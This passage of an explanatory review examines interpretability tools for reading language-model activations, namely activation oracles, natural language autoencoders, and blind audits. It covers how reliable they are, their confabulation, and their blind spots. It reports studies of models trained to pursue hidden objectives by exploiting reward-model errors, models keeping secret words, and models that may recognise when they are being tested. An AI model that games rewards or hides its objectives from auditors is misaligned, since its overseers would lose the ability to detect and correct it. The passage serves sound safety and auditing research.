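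The reference answers about patching are fairly reliable because they record what happened when researchers changed an activation. The reference descriptions of features are less reliable because another automatic method produced them. One of the trained explainers may even have improved on them, since its own descriptions predicted when features would be active slightly better (about 45 against 43, where 100 is perfect). However, the model that calculated these scores had learned from feature descriptions from the same public collection, so the scores are not an independent check.

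### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made one from a copy of each model they wanted to examine. They gave the copy the original model's activations along with a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?"

The correct answers came from the text that produced the activations. If the researchers instructed a model to talk like a pirate, for example, they already knew the answer to a question about its tone. Other training questions were about whether a film review was positive, or which words came just before or after a passage. The researchers could therefore produce about a million examples without interpreting any activations.

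However, an oracle can do well by reconstructing the text and answering from that, a problem known as text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to text inversion. It also found that their answers were often too vague to disprove, and that they confidently made things up when pressed for details.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore also tested oracles on information that was not in the text. In one test, they used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. They applied each oracle only to the model it was copied from or to fine-tuned versions of that model, so these results don't show whether an oracle made from a different model would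 do worse. They also report that oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little evidence.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce text inversion. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. They then trained the oracle to answer those questions from the activations for the first part. The new oracle was less vague, but it still often invented content.

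They found that repeating a question helps to identify invented answers. On a secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of the items had one. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp also found agreement between repeated answers useful, but they learned nothing useful from asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number.

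This is Regnault's test applied to oracles, and it has the same limit. An oracle may give the same wrong answer ten times, so consistency can't replace a check by another method. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read (2026)* points out that the activations may contain a concept that the oracle cannot put into words.

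### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders can be trained without a correct description of each activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores. Both models start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on summaries of text, which keeps the descriptions readable.

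After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the originals. But a description can help rebuild an activation and still contain falsehoods. For example, a description might include a king who never appears in the original text about a dynasty. The researchers found that descriptions usually got the theme right even when the details were wrong, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

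*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. Even so, a separate language model that read only the descriptions could pick out the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When the researchers trained their own autoencoders, invented content became more common as the rebuilt activations became more accurate. A different training method limited this increase.

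These percentages do not show how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's internal state. If a model's activations represent a user as probably Russian, a description that mentions this may be correct even though nothing in the text supports it. Lek and colleagues can check claims against the text, but the main reason to read activations is to learn things that are not in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used other methods to check such claims. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to examine the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. Because the training data and the activations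 are very different sources of evidence, this is the kind of agreement Hacking had in mind.

In another case, the descriptions suggested that the model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and calculated how this changed the rebuilt activation. When they made the same change to the model's activations, the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

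They had no such check for whether a model believed it was being tested, because nobody can observe that belief directly. They confirmed that the descriptions mentioned testing more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after they had made the tests more realistic. These results show that the descriptions vary with how much a transcript resembles a test, but not that they correctly report what the model believed. The descriptions might reflect signs of a test in the text that the model had not used.

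### Audits of planted objectives

An audit with a planted objective is the closest thing researchers have to Hacking's grid. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned, for example, that reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate even where it didn't belong. It also exploited supposed errors that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting.

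Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using a mixture of behavioural tests, sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it. One audit with four teams is a small sample, but it shows that people can find a hidden objective without being told what to look for, and that access to the weights and training data probably helps.

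Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to automated auditors. Auditors with natural language autoencoders found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than auditors without them, and could find it without seeing the training data. This is stronger evidence for the method than a plausible description would be, because the researchers knew the correct answer.

Researchers can also use planted rules to find out when a complicated method is unnecessary. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the oracles matched or beat the best purely behavioural methods on two of three secret-keeping tasks and did worse on the third. The best behavioural method was to start a sentence such as "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

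### Rules that nobody planted

Hacking's argument works because a microscope images a metal grid in much the same way as it images other small objects, but a planted rule may be easier to find than an unplanned one. Researchers usually plant a rule by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. Karvonen and colleagues mixed in ordinary conversations to reduce this effect, but they accept that real training changes a model in many more ways at once. Researchers also tend to plant rules they can describe in a sentence, and they know when an auditor has found the right one.

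Another difference is that a version of the model existed before the rule was planted. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested whether activation oracles depend on being made from such a version. They used small models trained to favour Italian food or to keep returning to military submarines. An oracle made from the original model could often detect either habit. An oracle made from a model that favoured Italian food mostly missed this preference in other models, but it detected the submarine habit about as well as the first oracle did. The researchers found the same pattern with secret words in a larger model.

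Their explanation is that an oracle learns to ignore whatever stays the same throughout its training. If the activations always contain a trace of Italian food, and no correct answer depends on it, the oracle doesn't learn to mention it. If a model acquired a habit early in its training, there may be no earlier version without that habit to make an oracle from.

This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that models are best explained by copies of themselves. But they asked about features and the effects of particular changes, which differ from one example to the next, while a standing rule may affect nearly every example in the same way. An oracle with activations like the target's may therefore be especially good at reading momentary states but especially bad at detecting a habit they share. Fornasiere and colleagues deliberately studied the worst case, in which the oracle's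 starting model fully shared the habit, so the problem may be milder in practice.

Success with planted rules sometimes carries over to rules that nobody planted. Nobody had planted Opus 4.6's habit of switching languages, but the autoencoder still helped researchers trace it to the training data. However, they already knew about the strange answers and were looking for a cause. An audit that finds nothing in an ordinary model is much harder to interpret. The model may have no hidden objective, or it may have one unlike any that researchers have tested the method on.

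### Changing a rule by training a model to report it

Li warns that training a model to report its rules may change those rules. Suppose a model's choices before training imply a preference weight of −50 for floor area. If it reports −20 after training, and its choices now also imply −20, the report is accurate for the trained model but not for the original. Researchers can detect this change by estimating the weight from the model's choices before and after training.

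Li and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the target model unchanged and training only a copy to explain it. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders use the same approach. But the copy is a different model from the one it describes, so its answers are not self-reports in the strict sense. They are closer to inspection results written in ordinary language. Li and colleagues say that such explanations must always be checked with more rigorous methods when much depends on them.

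Atkinson and colleagues avoided the problem in another way, by training their model on choices and never on reports. Their results with Qwen3-14B still suggest that training can affect whether a model can report a rule. Developers might therefore be able to make rules easier to report by controlling where training stores them. This would tell them more about the rules in models trained this way, but not necessarily about those in existing models.

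Developers who train a model to give reports that match inspection lose an independent check. If the inspection method has a blind spot, the model learns to give reports with the same blind spot, and the two will agree even when both are wrong. To keep agreement informative, developers would need to keep the results of at least one inspection method out of training.
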